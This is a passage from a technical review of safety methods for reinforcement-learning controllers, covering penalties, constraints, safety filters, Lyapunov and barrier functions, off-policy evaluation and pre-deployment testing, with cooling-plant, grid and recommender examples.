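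Approval also tends to cover a particular version of the controller and the plant. During the Trane trials, engineers changed the software that passed commands to the equipment several times. The published rules for handing back control depend on breaches, missing actions and observers' judgement. They do not require a return to shadow mode after the software or machinery changes, so a gradual loss of performance could go unnoticed for a long time.

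No rule requires a company to show that its recommender's main target reflects what users want. Under its launch rule, the company takes watch time or interactions as the target and tests whether they rose. The Digital Services Act requires large platforms to look for harm, which is a narrower question than whether people are satisfied with what they watch, and smaller services are exempt from its risk assessments. Tests that last a few weeks can also miss effects that build up over months. A company could keep a small group of users on the old policy for a year and compare them with everyone else, but neither its launch rule nor the Act specifically requires this.

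## Which methods keep a controller within its limits?

An operator's limits take effect only once an engineer builds them into the controller. Penalties and constraints shape what the controller learns during training, while safety filters check each command before the equipment receives it. Su and colleagues divide the methods used in power systems into those that guarantee in theory that the system never crosses a limit and those that only make crossings less likely. The theoretical guarantees depend on assumptions about the plant, and in simulated tests small changes to those assumptions made the difference between five violations and hundreds.

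### Penalties in the reward

The simplest method subtracts something from the reward when the system approaches or crosses a limit. Zhan and colleagues trained the Tsinghua cooling controller on this reward, given here in slightly altered notation:

$$r = r_0 - \beta_1\sum_m f_m^3 - \beta_2\sum_n \ln\!\left(1+e^{T_n-\rho_T}\right) - \beta_3\sum_m o_m - \beta_4\sum_m \ln\!\left(1+e^{L_m-\rho_L}\right)$$

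Here f_m is the fan speed of cooling unit m, cubed to reflect the fan's power use, and o_m is the opening of its water valve. T_n is the temperature at cold-aisle sensor n, which should stay below the threshold ρ_T. L_m is the temperature of the air leaving unit m, and its threshold is ρ_L. The constant r_0 keeps the reward positive, and the β values set the weight of each part.

The formula discourages temperature violations without forbidding them, because its temperature term rises smoothly through the threshold. For one cold-aisle sensor, the term is 0.05 at three degrees below the threshold, 0.31 at one degree below, 0.69 (ln 2) at the threshold, 1.31 at one degree above and 3.05 at three degrees above.

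Summing the sensors' terms can even make a violation look like an improvement. If ten sensors all read one degree below the threshold, their terms total 3.13. If nine of them fall to three degrees below and the tenth rises to two degrees above, the total drops to 2.56, so the temperature score improves although one sensor is over the limit. Raising β₂ would not change which total is lower, because it multiplies both.

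The Tsinghua controller broke no limits in its production trial, but its reward did not guarantee that result. Its policy also stayed close to the commands of the old controller, which had kept the room cool for many months.

Penalties have another weakness when a controller learns on the system it is running, because it has to experience violations before it can learn to avoid them. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2022) measured this in the building simulator EnergyPlus in *Green Data Center Cooling Control via Physics-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They gave a learned controller a target of about 21°C and a penalty for leaving a band around it. The safety limit was 32°C. In some settings, there were more than 1,000 violations during the first 50 days of learning, which contain 4,800 control periods of 15 minutes. Some violations exceeded the limit by more than 15°C. Changing the target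 temperature did not solve the problem.

### Constraints on averages

A constrained Markov decision process gives violations a budget instead of a price. With a cost c for each violation, such as 1 for every step above the limit, training looks for

$$\max_{\pi}\; J_R(\pi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\sum_{t}\gamma^t c_t\right] \le d$$

J_R is the expected total reward, J_C is the expected total cost and d is the budget. The usual way to solve this is with a Lagrange multiplier λ, which acts as an adjustable price:

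$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\; J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi)-d\big), \qquad \lambda \leftarrow \max\!\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(J_C(\pi)-d)\big)$$

Training alternates between improving the policy under the current penalty weight on violations, λ, and adjusting λ, with η setting the size of each adjustment. λ rises if the policy goes over its violation budget and falls if it stays under. Luo and colleagues had found it very hard to decide how large a penalty each violation should carry. With the multiplier λ, the managers would only have to set the budget, because training would adjust the penalty.

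However, the budget limits only the average. Suppose the managers of a server room allow an average of one overheated five-minute step a day, with no discounting. A policy that keeps the room within its temperature limit for 99 days and then overheats it for 100 steps on the 100th day, more than eight hours, meets this budget exactly.

Su and colleagues accept such budgets for tasks like scheduling batteries, where a brief deviation does little harm if the long-term average is acceptable. Some voltage and line limits also tolerate short excursions. One voltage study in their review counts only the part of a deviation beyond 5 per cent of the nominal value, so a point on the network at 93 per cent counts as 0.02. But an average cannot express the many grid limits that apply at every instant.

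Kushwaha and Biron (2025), in *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*, contrast expected cost with requirements that the limit hold at every step, or that it hold throughout a whole run with at least a given probability. Wang and colleagues require each temperature reading to be within the limit with a probability above 1 − ε, which is much weaker than requiring this for the whole run. With ε = 0.001, a year's 35,040 readings could include about 35 violations on average.

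Averages also make poor training signals. Hao, Liu and Xu (2026) point out in *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* that as violations become rarer, training receives less information about how to avoid the remaining ones. Updating the multiplier λ can also be unstable. For example, λ may be low after a period with few violations, and the policy then drifts back towards the limit until new violations raise λ again.

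Hao and colleagues also distinguish a state that is safe now from one that can stay safe under the current policy. A plant that has just switched off a chiller may be within its temperature limit but certain to exceed it, because the chiller cannot restart for two hours. The immediate cost in that state is still zero, so they train a network to estimate future risk. In its simplest form, the risk is γ^N, where N is the number of steps until the first violation. With γ = 0.99, a violation 100 steps away gives a risk of 0.37, and a run that never breaks the limit gives 0.

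Their method then looks for policy changes that both raise the expected reward and lower the expected risk. They prove that sufficiently small updates do both if the directions of improvement are exact, but in practice the software has to estimate these directions from sampled runs. In an emergency-braking test, the policy remained safe from every starting state they evaluated and on average came within 1.05 per cent of the best possible result. They did not test it on a cooling plant or a grid.

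### Projection onto permitted actions

A safety filter checks the policy's proposed actions while the controller is running, and it does not depend on how well the policy has learned. For an action constraint, the check can be exact. If a setpoint must lie between 40 and 52°F and the policy proposes 54°F, the filter sends 52°F. This is the strongest guarantee available, but it covers only the command. To enforce an observation constraint, which limits a measured value, the filter must predict how the action will affect that value.

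A projection filter looks for the permitted action closest to the proposed one:

$$a^{*} = \arg\min_{a'}\; \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert a' - a\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \hat{T}_i(a') \le u_i \;\text{ for every sensor } i$$

Here a is the policy's proposal, T̂_i is the predicted temperature at sensor i and u_i is that sensor's limit. If the proposal already meets every limit, it stays the same. Keeping the change small preserves as much as possible of what the policy has learned. BCOOLER applied a similar check inside its search.

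The filter is only as accurate as T̂. Wang and colleagues first tried a neural network that predicts the next temperature from recent states and actions. When trained on random actions, including unsafe ones, the network had an average error below 0.5°C. It predicted unsafe states badly when trained only on records from the ordinary controller, which had never produced any. Collecting the missing data would have required overheating the servers.

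They replaced the network with a physical energy balance, which in its steady form is

$$T = T_{in} + \frac{\rho\,P}{\alpha\, f}$$

T is the temperature of the room, T_in the temperature of the supplied air, P the servers' power, f the airflow and ρ the density of air. Ordinary records are enough to fit the one unknown number, α. The form of the formula matters more than the amount of data. Suppose the air enters at 16°C and warms by 10 degrees in the room. Halving the airflow doubles the warming, so the room reaches 36°C. A straight line fitted around normal operation would predict only 31°C. If the limit were 32°C, a filter using that line would wrongly allow the command.

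The full system, called Safari, first trains the policy offline to imitate the existing controller. The policy then learns online while the filter corrects its commands. In an earlier experiment without the filter, imitation shortened learning from about 400 days to about 50. The second version of the filter follows how the temperature changes during each 15-minute period instead of assuming it has settled. It finds a correction in at most 0.2 seconds.

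With a simple daily pattern of server load, this second version had five violations in 50 simulated days of learning. A reward penalty and a projection filter with a model that was linear in the action each had about 500. The projection filter's violations were much smaller, with three-quarters of them within 2.3°C of the limit, compared with 14.5°C for the penalty. The two filters correct commands in the same way, so the difference between five and 500 violations comes from the model.

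Another competing method ran the learned controller until the room overheated, then switched to maximum cooling. It also had hundreds of violations, because a fallback that starts only after a breach cannot prevent the first one. The Trane plants used a similar automatic rule, but their controller also screened actions before taking them and explored far more cautiously.

The team then ran the simulator on load recorded at a data centre with 4,000 servers. Load could now rise within a control period, so a third version of the filter assumed the steepest rise in the earlier records.

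| Controller (simulated) | Average power of the data centre | Violations during learning | Three-quarters of violations were within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in rules | 110.7 kW | Not reported | Not reported |
| Learned, with reward penalty | 79.5 kW | 3,446 | 7.1°C of the limit |
| Learned, with second filter | 81.3 kW | 42 | 1.3°C |
| Learned, with third filter | 82.2 kW | 18 | 0.7°C |

The third filter removed more than 99 per cent of the violations and still saved 25.7 per cent of total power, only 2.5 percentage points less than the penalty. It is unclear how much of the saving came from learning, because the built-in rules adjusted only the temperature of the supplied air, while the learned controller also adjusted the airflow. Ordinary rules that made better use of the airflow might have saved part of the same energy.

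The remaining violations are unsurprising, because the second filter's model had an average error of just under 0.9°C and the filter allowed predictions right up to the limit, with no margin. The filter also checked the average temperature over the period, and a room that is warming ends the period above its average. Wang and colleagues concede that guaranteeing no violations is difficult because server load is partly random. They suggest adding a standby cooling unit that starts when second-by-second monitoring shows that the room is close to its limit.

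### Forward simulation on a simulated grid

When a system has thousands of interacting parts, a filter, often called a shield, can simulate each command one step ahead and block it if the simulation shows a violation. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) tests a shield only in Grid2Op, a simulator for automatic grid control.

Line loading, the flow through a power line divided by its rated capacity, must not exceed 1. At every step the policy proposes a change to the grid, such as disconnecting a line. The shield simulates the change and blocks it if the highest loading would pass a threshold. The study compares a flat policy, which chooses grid actions directly, with a hierarchical one, in which a high-level policy chooses a general change and a lower layer carries it out. A run lasts at most 200 steps and ends early if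 the grid collapses.

In the hardest test, a line failed in each of 20 runs. The flat policy lasted 50 steps on average, with an average peak loading of 1.21. Adding the shield extended this to 158 steps, with about 24 vetoes per run, but the average peak was still 1.14, well over the limit the shield was meant to enforce. The hierarchical policy with the shield completed all 200 steps with an average peak of 0.85.

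Malik describes the limit as a hard one that holds however good the policy is, but the figure of 1.14 contradicts this. The way the shield replaces vetoed actions may explain why. The main text describes a search for the nearest permitted action, but in the appendix the shield does nothing instead. After a line failure, the remaining lines may already be overloaded, and doing nothing leaves them that way, so the shield needs a good replacement action as well as the ability to block harmful ones.

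The study also does not show how much the shield contributed to the best result. The shield intervened only once in every four runs with the hierarchical policy, and the line-failure test did not include that policy without a shield. On a larger grid without forced failures, the unshielded flat policy completed all 200 steps with an average peak of 0.88, compared with 0.87 for the full system. The paper is a single-author preprint that still contains placeholder text for its charts, so these figures need independent confirmation.

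The test also favoured the shield, because the shield predicted the grid's behaviour with the same model that simulated the grid. An operator would have only an approximate model and incomplete measurements. Because the shield looks one step ahead, it also misses overloads that build up over several steps, which Malik lists as a limitation.

### Lyapunov functions

One-step prediction leaves the controller free to approach a limit so fast that it cannot stop in time. Control engineers deal with this by proving something about every later step. A Lyapunov function V measures how far the system is from a desired state. It is zero at that state and positive everywhere else, and the controller must never let it increase:

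$$V(x_{t+1}) \le V(x_t)$$

For a room with a target of 24°C, V can be defined as (T − 24)², where T is the room's temperature. A limit of 27°C then corresponds to V = 9. V must never rise, so if the room is at 26°C, where V is 4, the next temperature must lie between 22 and 26°C. A room that starts between 21 and 27°C therefore stays in that range. A stricter condition, that V must fall by a set amount at each step until it reaches zero, also guarantees that the room returns to its target.

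Lyapunov functions are mainly used to prove stability, so they can be needlessly strict as a safety rule. In this example, the rule does not let the room warm from 26 to 26.5°C, although both temperatures are well within the limit. Preventing that harmless change uses energy.

A suitable V is also hard to find for a complicated plant. Researchers increasingly train a neural network to serve as V, with a loss that measures how badly it violates the conditions at a sample of states. A loss of zero shows that the conditions hold at those states, but they may still fail between them. Kushwaha and Biron call this gap an open problem, along with the risk that the plant later enters operating conditions unlike those in the training data. Some methods accept small regions where the conditions fail. Others need a safe controller to start from, and a cooling plant's existing rules usually provide one.

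### Barrier functions

A barrier function h describes the limit itself. In the convention that Kushwaha and Biron use, h is zero or negative when the system is safe. For a temperature limit of 27°C, h = T − 27. The controller must meet

$$h(x_{t+1}) \le (1-\eta)\,h(x_t), \qquad 0 \le \eta \le 1$$

The number η sets what fraction of the remaining margin the controller may use in one step. With η = 0.5, at least half the margin must remain. With η = 1, the next temperature only has to be at or below the limit.

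Suppose the room is at 26°C and the filter uses the model T′ = T + 1.2 − 2u, where T′ is the temperature after one step and u is the cooling effort. Servers add 1.2 degrees per step, and full cooling (u = 1) removes 2. The margin is one degree, so T′ may be at most 26.5°C:

$$26 + 1.2 - 2u \le 26.5 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad u \ge 0.35$$

If the policy proposes u = 0.2, the model predicts 26.8°C. That is below the limit but uses up 80 per cent of the margin, so the filter raises u to 0.35, the minimum it allows at the current temperature. The minimum rises to 0.475 at 26.5°C and about 0.54 at 26.75°C, and it continues towards 0.6, the effort that exactly balances the servers' heat. If the model is right, the temperature can approach 27°C but never cross it.

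If the servers actually add 1.8 degrees, the filtered action takes the room to 26 + 1.8 − 0.7 = 27.1°C, which breaks the limit even though the filter's calculation was correct. An engineer who knows that the heat gain can reach 1.8 can put that figure in the model, which raises the minimum effort to 0.65 and extends the guarantee to every gain up to 1.8. But on an ordinary step with a gain of 1.2, the room then cools to 25.9°C, and the operator pays for cooling that the limit did not require.

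The proof also assumes that a permitted action always exists. Suppose a fault restricts u to 0.5, so that cooling removes only one degree per step. The filter can meet its condition at 26°C and at 26.5°C, but at 26.75°C it needs u = 0.54 and has no permitted action. The violation was already unavoidable at 26°C, because the room warms by at least 0.2 degrees per step whatever the controller does. A valid barrier function has to exclude such states from the start, so designing one requires knowing the equipment's capacity. Otherwise the operator needs a fallback with more cooling power than the learned controller can use.

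Engineers can combine the two functions in one filter, which uses the barrier to keep the system safe and the Lyapunov condition to return it to its target. The conditions may conflict, so the filter usually allows violations of the Lyapunov condition but penalises them. Kushwaha and Biron say the remaining problem is to show that some action always satisfies both conditions when the model is uncertain. They also find that the main obstacles to using any of these methods at scale are large numbers of variables and states that sensors only partly reveal, both of which occur in a large cooling plant.

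The term "barrier function" has two uses. In optimisation, it means a penalty that grows near the edge of the permitted region. Adding this penalty to the training objective only encourages compliance, which may be why Su and colleagues list barrier functions among the methods that do so. The other use is in a filter that enforces the inequality above at each step, which gives a much stronger guarantee.

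### Secondary responses as constraints

Recommenders have no equation for how a person's mood will change in the next five minutes, so their designers mostly rely on averages and on staying close to known behaviour. Constrained reinforcement learning suits the common case where a company wants more of one response without losing others. It maximises watch time, for example, while keeping the expected number of likes above a floor d:

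$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\sum_t \gamma^t w_t\right] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \ell_t\right] \ge d$$

Here w_t is watch time and ℓ_t is 1 if the user likes the video. A multiplier λ, the value of a like in seconds of watching, combines the two into a single reward, w_t + λℓ_t. Suppose video X brings 60 seconds and a 1 per cent chance of a like, and video Y brings 50 seconds and a 4 per cent chance. X ranks higher until λ passes about 333 seconds. If the policy keeps missing the floor, λ keeps rising until Y ranks higher.

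This method improves on fixed weights because the company states which losses it will accept. The company also does this with guardrail metrics at launch, but here the limit affects training too.

The floor still applies to an average, which is hard to measure when responses are rare. If users like one video in 100, estimating the rate to within about half a per cent of its value takes some 40,000 likes, or four million views. This is an example of the sparse signal that Hao and colleagues describe. Reports of offensive content are much rarer than likes, so their rate is even harder to measure.

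### Staying close to the production policy

A company can also limit how far a new policy π departs from the production policy π₀, whose effects it already knows. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$\mathbb{E}_{s}\!\left[\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,\ln\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_0(a\mid s)}\right] \le \varepsilon$$

The divergence between two policies is zero when they agree and grows as they differ. Tsinghua's cooling controller and Tencent's weight-setting policy both use versions of this idea, which works best against errors in estimated values.

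The divergence is a weak safeguard against rare harmful items. Raising an item's probability from 0.01 to 0.1 per cent makes it ten times as common but adds only about 0.0014 to the divergence. Moving a popular item from 50 to 60 per cent adds about 0.02, roughly 14 times as much. A limit on the ratio π/π₀ protects better. With a limit of 2, a disturbing video that the production policy shows in one of 1,000 recommendations can appear in at most two of 1,000 in the same situation, and an item that the production policy never shows is still never shown.

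This guarantee covers only a single decision. Over a session the ratios multiply, as they do in the exact version of YouTube's correction, so a sequence of recommendations that almost never occurred before may become fairly common. Staying close to the production policy also preserves any harm that policy already does.

### Conformal action sets

Conformal methods adjust a threshold from observed errors until the error rate reaches a chosen level. Si and Wei (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Conformal Action Sets*, use one to decide how many candidate items a recommender should keep. A network estimates each item's long-term value, and the system keeps the items whose estimated value is within τ of the best. A miss occurs when the kept set contains no item that counts as good. After each recommendation the threshold changes by

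$$\tau_{t+1} = \tau_t + \eta\,(e_t - \alpha)$$

where e_t is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, and α is the target miss rate. With α = 0.1 and η = 0.05, a miss widens the threshold by 0.045 and a success narrows it by 0.005. One miss therefore balances nine successes, which is exactly a miss rate of 10 per cent. Si and Wei prove that after T recommendations

$$\left|\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} e_t - \alpha\right| \le \frac{W+\eta}{\eta\,T}$$

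W is the range spanned by the initial threshold and the thresholds that would have been just wide enough at each step. The bound holds even if users change and the policy keeps learning, which is unusual for a guarantee about recommenders. With W = 1, the miss rate after 1,000 recommendations lies within 2.1 percentage points of the target. After 20 recommendations the bound is greater than 1, so it rules out no miss rate and gives a person little assurance in a single session.

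It also does not protect users from harmful items, since a set with one good video and nine disturbing ones counts as a success. Si and Wei cite other work that uses conformal methods to limit unwanted recommendations. That is closer to a safety limit, but it requires data on which items users did not want.

In their experiments, an item is "good" if its chance of an immediate click or like is close to the highest available. The simulator can check this for every item. A live service records responses only to the items it shows, so it would need a separate model to estimate whether the set contained a good item. They tested two variants in 19 simulated configurations based on film ratings and data from the video platform Kuaishou. In each, at least one variant recommended a range of items 1.11 to 5.21 times as wide as the best of four other methods did, with sessions of similar length. They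 did not run a live test.

### When the measurement misses the harm

Every method above limits a value that the system records or predicts, so a sensor that reads low can hide a violation, as may have happened in the Trane trials. An engineer who knows the sensor's largest possible error, say one degree, can restore the guarantee by lowering a 27°C limit to 26°C, but this requires more cooling.

Sensor placement also matters. The first three versions of Safari treated the room as having one temperature. Wang and colleagues built a fourth for a room with 299 simulated servers and nine sensors in each of its cold and hot aisles. It used about 14 per cent less power than PID control and almost always kept the temperature difference between the aisles within the 20°C limit. A hot spot between the sensors would not count as a violation under this rule.

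In recommender systems, the largest measurement error is rarely known. Suppose a company allows one report of offensive content per 10,000 slates, and one in 50 offended users files a report. The limit permits 50 offended users per 10,000 slates. If a new policy shows such content mainly to people who seldom report it, reports can fall while more users are offended. The share of offended users who file reports can change with the policy, whereas a thermometer's error does not usually depend on which controller is running. Asking a random sample of users whether they were offended would help the company check that share.

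The table lists the methods roughly from weakest to strongest. Closeness to the production policy and conformal action sets are harder to rank because neither limits violations directly.

| Method | What it guarantees | Main assumption | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward penalty | Nothing at any single step | The weights reflect how serious a violation is | A large enough gain elsewhere outweighs the penalty |
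| Lagrange multiplier | Average cost within a budget | Training converges and estimates the cost well | Rare but severe runs; too few violations to learn from |
| Closeness to the production policy | Limited change in what each decision shows | The production policy is acceptable | Small changes that add up over a session; existing harm |
| Conformal action set | A long-run rate of keeping a good item | Reliable feedback on whether the set contains one | Short sessions; a poor definition of "good" |
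| Projection or forward simulation | No predicted violation at the next step | An accurate model and a permitted replacement | Model error; violations that build up over several steps |
| Lyapunov function | The system stays in a safe region and, in the strict version, returns to its target | The condition holds throughout that region | A learned function that fails between the tested states |
| Barrier function | The system never crosses the limit | Known bounds on model error and enough control capacity | Disturbances beyond the bounds; no permitted action |
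| Check on the command itself | Every command within its limits | Software enforces the correct limits | A permitted command that still has a harmful effect |

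## How can a controller be tested before and during its first use?

Even with these safeguards, an operator needs evidence of how the finished controller behaves. Before the first live use, this evidence must come from old records or a simulator. Once live use begins, it comes from trials, which are usually too short to reveal rare failures.

### Estimating a new policy from old logs

Off-policy evaluation estimates how a new policy would perform from data recorded under another. The usual method, importance weighting, multiplies each logged reward by the ratio of probabilities that YouTube's correction uses in training:

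$$\hat V(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\pi(a_i\mid x_i)}{\pi_0(a_i\mid x_i)}\, r_i$$

Here π is the new policy and π₀ the logging policy. Record i contains the situation x_i, the action a_i and the reward r_i.

Suppose a service shows each user either video A or video B. The logging policy showed B 10 per cent of the time, and the new policy would show it 80 per cent of the time. Each logged B counts 0.8/0.1 = 8 times, and each logged A counts 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22 times. Among 10,000 records, the 1,000 or so with B count as about 8,000, and the 9,000 or so with A count as about 2,000, which is the mix the new policy would produce. If users like A 5 per cent of the time and B 10 per cent, the estimate averages 9 per cent, the correct figure for the new policy.

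The estimate is right on average but noisy, because every like for B counts eight times. With 10,000 records, its standard error is 0.8 percentage points. Running the new policy itself for 10,000 recommendations would give a standard error of 0.29 points, so matching that precision from logs takes nearly eight times as many records. If the logging policy had shown B only 1 per cent of the time, each like for B would count 80 times, and matching it would take about 78 times as many records. These estimates generally become less reliable as the new policy differs more from the logging policy (*Exploiting Similarities in A/B Testing with Off-Policy Estimation*, 2025).

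Sequences are harder still because the weights for each step are multiplied together, as in the exact version of YouTube's correction. Whole slates have a similar problem, since the logs may never contain the exact ranking the new policy would show. Engineers can weight each position separately, but only by assuming that the items around a video do not affect how users respond to it.

A learned model of the rewards can reduce the noise but, used alone, is biased wherever its predictions are wrong. The doubly robust method uses weighted records to correct this bias. If the model predicts 5 per cent likes for A and 7 per cent for B, its estimate for the new policy is 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 7 = 6.6 per cent. In the logged records, B received 3 percentage points more likes than predicted. Records of B make up a tenth of the log and count eight times each, so the correction adds 0.1 × 8 × 3 = 2.4 points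 and brings the estimate to the true value of 9 per cent.

### When nobody has tried the new action

Importance weighting works only if the logging policy had some chance of taking every action that the new policy might take, a condition called common support. A cooling plant run by fixed rules usually doesn't meet this condition. If the rules always set the chilled water to 44°F in certain conditions and the learned controller would choose 47°F, the denominator of the weight is zero, and there will be no records of that choice to weight however long the plant runs under those rules.

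The formula still returns a number, so the failure is easy to miss. Tanaka, Muroi and colleagues (2026), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies*, prove that the formula effectively assigns a reward of zero to the missing actions. In their example, the logging policy always shows the same ranking of three items, and the new policy would choose that ranking 10 per cent of the time. If all the rankings earned the same reward, the estimate would be a tenth of the true value. In a cooling plant, where the reward is negative energy use, the estimate would instead be too high. A reward of zero means that the untried settings appear to use no energy, which makes the new controller look much better than it is.

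Fixed rules leave some useful evidence at the points where they switch. If a rule starts a second chiller at 500 tons of load, hours at 495 and 505 tons are nearly alike except for the number of chillers running. *Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies* (2022) uses cases close to such boundaries. Comparing these hours can show whether 500 tons is a good place to switch, but it gives no evidence about water at 47°F.

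Recommenders are often better placed to meet this condition. *Breaking Determinism* (2025) describes services that occasionally pick items at random or shuffle their order, so that most items keep some chance of appearing. It contrasts them with advertising auctions, where the highest bidder always wins. But Tanaka and colleagues, several of whom work at Sony, report that large industrial services often rank deterministically too, because randomising over so many items is inefficient and risky. Engineers must therefore check whether each service's logs meet the condition.

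Tanaka and colleagues propose using the randomness in what users click. In their example, the third item has a 20 per cent chance of a click under the old ranking and 48 per cent under the new policy, so each recorded click on it counts 2.4 times. The estimate is unbiased if every item that could receive clicks under the new policy had some chance of a click under the old ranking, and if what happens after the click depends only on the item. The method helps when the new policy reorders items that users already see, but it cannot estimate the value of an item that the old ranking never displayed, because that item had no chance of a click. The company also has to estimate the click probabilities, which adds another source of error.

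A company that expects to evaluate new policies can add randomness to its logging policy in advance. But *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) points out that the logging policy serves real users, and the company wants them to have a good experience. In the example with two videos, showing B 10 per cent of the time instead of 1 per cent cuts the number of records needed by about nine-tenths, but if B turns out to be a bad video, ten times as many people will have seen it.

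### Simulators and their gap from the real system

The sim-to-real gap is the difference between a policy's performance in a simulator and its performance on the real system. *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* (2025) lists two common causes: real sensor readings differ from the simulated ones, and mechanical parts respond with a delay that most simulators leave out.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump and Underfloor Heating Control* (Manjavacas, Suárez-Caro and colleagues, 2026) describes problems that arose when a team from the University of Granada and the company Georg Fischer moved a learned controller from a digital twin into an occupied house. Every half hour, the controller sets the temperature of the heat pump's water and opens or closes the underfloor heating valves. Two of the readings it had used in simulation were not available in the house, so the team retrained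 it without them. Indoor humidity jumped whenever someone showered and left the bathroom door open, an effect the twin had not included. The valves' Wi-Fi relays were inside a metal enclosure that weakened the signal, and a lost connection could leave a valve in the wrong position until the next decision. Residents also kept adjusting the thermostats because the floor took so long to warm up.

The controller kept the rooms within their comfort ranges with few exceptions. Manjavacas and colleagues trained it entirely in the twin, which they had corrected using measurements from the house. The trial ran in late winter and early spring, so it missed the coldest months, and it did not compare the controller with a conventional one. It therefore supports the claim that the controller keeps rooms comfortable in mild weather, but the claims about energy savings depend on simulation.

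A twin with a small average error can still be too inaccurate to show which of two policies saves more energy. The data-centre twin that Zhang and colleagues built predicts the total power of the cooling plant with an average error of 1.86 per cent. In the twin, a policy that controlled only the air-handling units saved 3.08 per cent, and one that also controlled the chilled-water temperature saved 4.09 per cent. The error is nearly twice the difference between these savings. Errors that affect both policies equally would cancel out in the comparison, but these may not, because the second policy consistently chose colder water than the conventional rules.

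Twins are also expensive to build. According to *Building2Building* (2026), every new building needs its own, and policies trained in one building rarely work in another. It proposes training a policy across many simulated buildings, including the target building, so that no single model has to be very detailed. *The Smart Buildings Control Suite* (2024) offers a simpler simulator that engineers can configure quickly and calibrate with a building's data. A rough simulator may be good enough for training, since live data can correct the policy later. Approving the first live use requires a more accurate simulator, because the operator then bears the risk of its errors.

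Few studies measure the gap between simulated and real performance for their own controller. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues cite a review in which only 11 per cent of studies of reinforcement learning for building control had applied it in a real building. *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap* (2026) describes a physical test platform for measuring this gap. The platform's developers took a controller trained in simulation and ran it first in the simulator, then with real-world inputs, and then on the full physical system. They found a severe gap. Testing in these steps helps to separate the effects of unfamiliar inputs from those of real equipment.

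### BCOOLER's tests of known relationships

Luo and colleagues had no accurate simulator of the Trane plants, so they tested the controller's prediction model directly. Accuracy on recorded data was a poor test, because an early model had predicted energy use well even though its predictions did not change with the settings. If a model predicts the same energy use for chilled water at 42, 44 and 46°F, the controller has no basis for choosing a temperature.

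In each test, the team took a recorded situation, changed one setting while keeping everything else fixed, and compared the change in the prediction with the change that engineers expected. One test moved the chillers' setpoint half a degree up and down from 42°F. Another changed the number of running chillers from two to one. The expected changes came from cooling experts and from records of similar conditions. For example, the team compared the power used by one and two chillers only when the outdoor wet-bulb temperature, which reflects both heat and humidity, was between 55 and 60°F.

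Early models failed these tests. The average error across them, which became the main criterion for deployment, is in slightly altered notation:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\left[\frac{1}{D}\sum_{d=1}^{D}\frac{|\hat\Delta_{d,r}-\Delta_{d,r}|}{m_r}\right]$$

Δ is the expected change for relationship r in situation d, and Δ̂ is the change the model predicts. If a warmer setpoint should cut energy use by 1 per cent and the model predicts no change, the error is one percentage point. Dividing by m_r puts errors in energy, temperature and flow on a similar scale. A lower score is better.

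Luo and colleagues also used the tests to guide repairs, giving each part of the model fewer inputs, mainly the settings that directly affect what it predicts. Most relationships improved, but the model still failed to capture the effect of the number of condenser-water pumps, which use a lot of power. This was one reason the team eventually trained only on data from the learned controller.

These tests are easy to run, and they exposed a fault that would have made the controller's choices almost arbitrary. But they can check only relationships that engineers already know. New savings often come from unusual combinations of settings, and a test that changes one setting at a time may miss how two of them interact. The expected changes were also based partly on the baseline's narrow records. Luo and colleagues could not run different models side by side on the plants, so they do not know how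 much models with better scores increased the savings.

### DEPLOY-RL and its three verdicts

In *DEPLOY-RL*, Jang, Baek and colleagues (2026) use a statistical procedure to decide whether a controller should go live. It has three possible verdicts: deploy, reject or abstain. If the verdict is to abstain, the plant stays under conventional control. They tested the procedure on simulations of a paper machine and a chemical plant often used as a benchmark.

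The operator first writes a "contract" that describes the conditions the controller must handle, such as sensor noise, delayed responses and gradual drift. Each simulated run receives a score based on how often the controller broke limits, how bad the worst outcomes were and how long it took to recover. A run that scores below 0.8 counts as a failure. A controller is unsafe if it fails in more than 5 per cent of conditions drawn from the contract.

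Testing conditions at random would waste most runs on cases that the controller handles easily or obviously fails. After 50 initial runs, the software therefore fits a statistical model that predicts the score μ(x) for any condition x, along with its uncertainty σ(x). The next run uses the condition with the highest value of

$$-\,|\mu(x)-0.8| + \beta\,\sigma(x) + \gamma\,w(x)$$

The first term gives more weight to conditions near the boundary between success and failure, the second to conditions where the model's predictions are uncertain, and the third to conditions that are likely under the contract. This search needed about 152 runs per controller, compared with 185 to 320 for three other methods.

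A neural network then converts the search results into p̂, an estimate of the risk that the controller is unsafe. To find out how far to trust the network, the team applies it to 500 other controllers and establishes with fresh simulations which of them are unsafe. The network's shortfall is 1 − p̂ for an unsafe controller and zero for a safe one. The safety margin q is the 451st smallest of the 500 shortfalls, so roughly 90 per cent of them are no larger than q. This is the conformal step. The rule is then:

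- deploy if p̂ + q is at most 0.05;
- reject if p̂ is above 0.05;
- abstain otherwise.

With q = 0.03, the rule deploys a controller with an estimated risk of 0.01, abstains at 0.03 and rejects at 0.2. If the network is so poor that it assigns a risk below 0.95 to 50 or more unsafe controllers among the 500, q exceeds 0.05 and the rule cannot deploy any candidate.

Averaged over the two simulated plants, 4.4 per cent of the controllers that DEPLOY-RL deployed were unsafe, compared with 8.6 per cent for the main competing method. Its coverage, the share of controllers that received a definite verdict, was 88.6 per cent, compared with 79.8 per cent. Coverage includes rejections, so it does not show how many controllers went live. With coverage held at 85 per cent for every method, DEPLOY-RL's rate of false approvals was 4.8 per cent and the closest competitor's was 7.2 per cent, a smaller advantage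 than in the first comparison. Removing the option to abstain raised DEPLOY-RL's rate of false approvals to 16.4 per cent.

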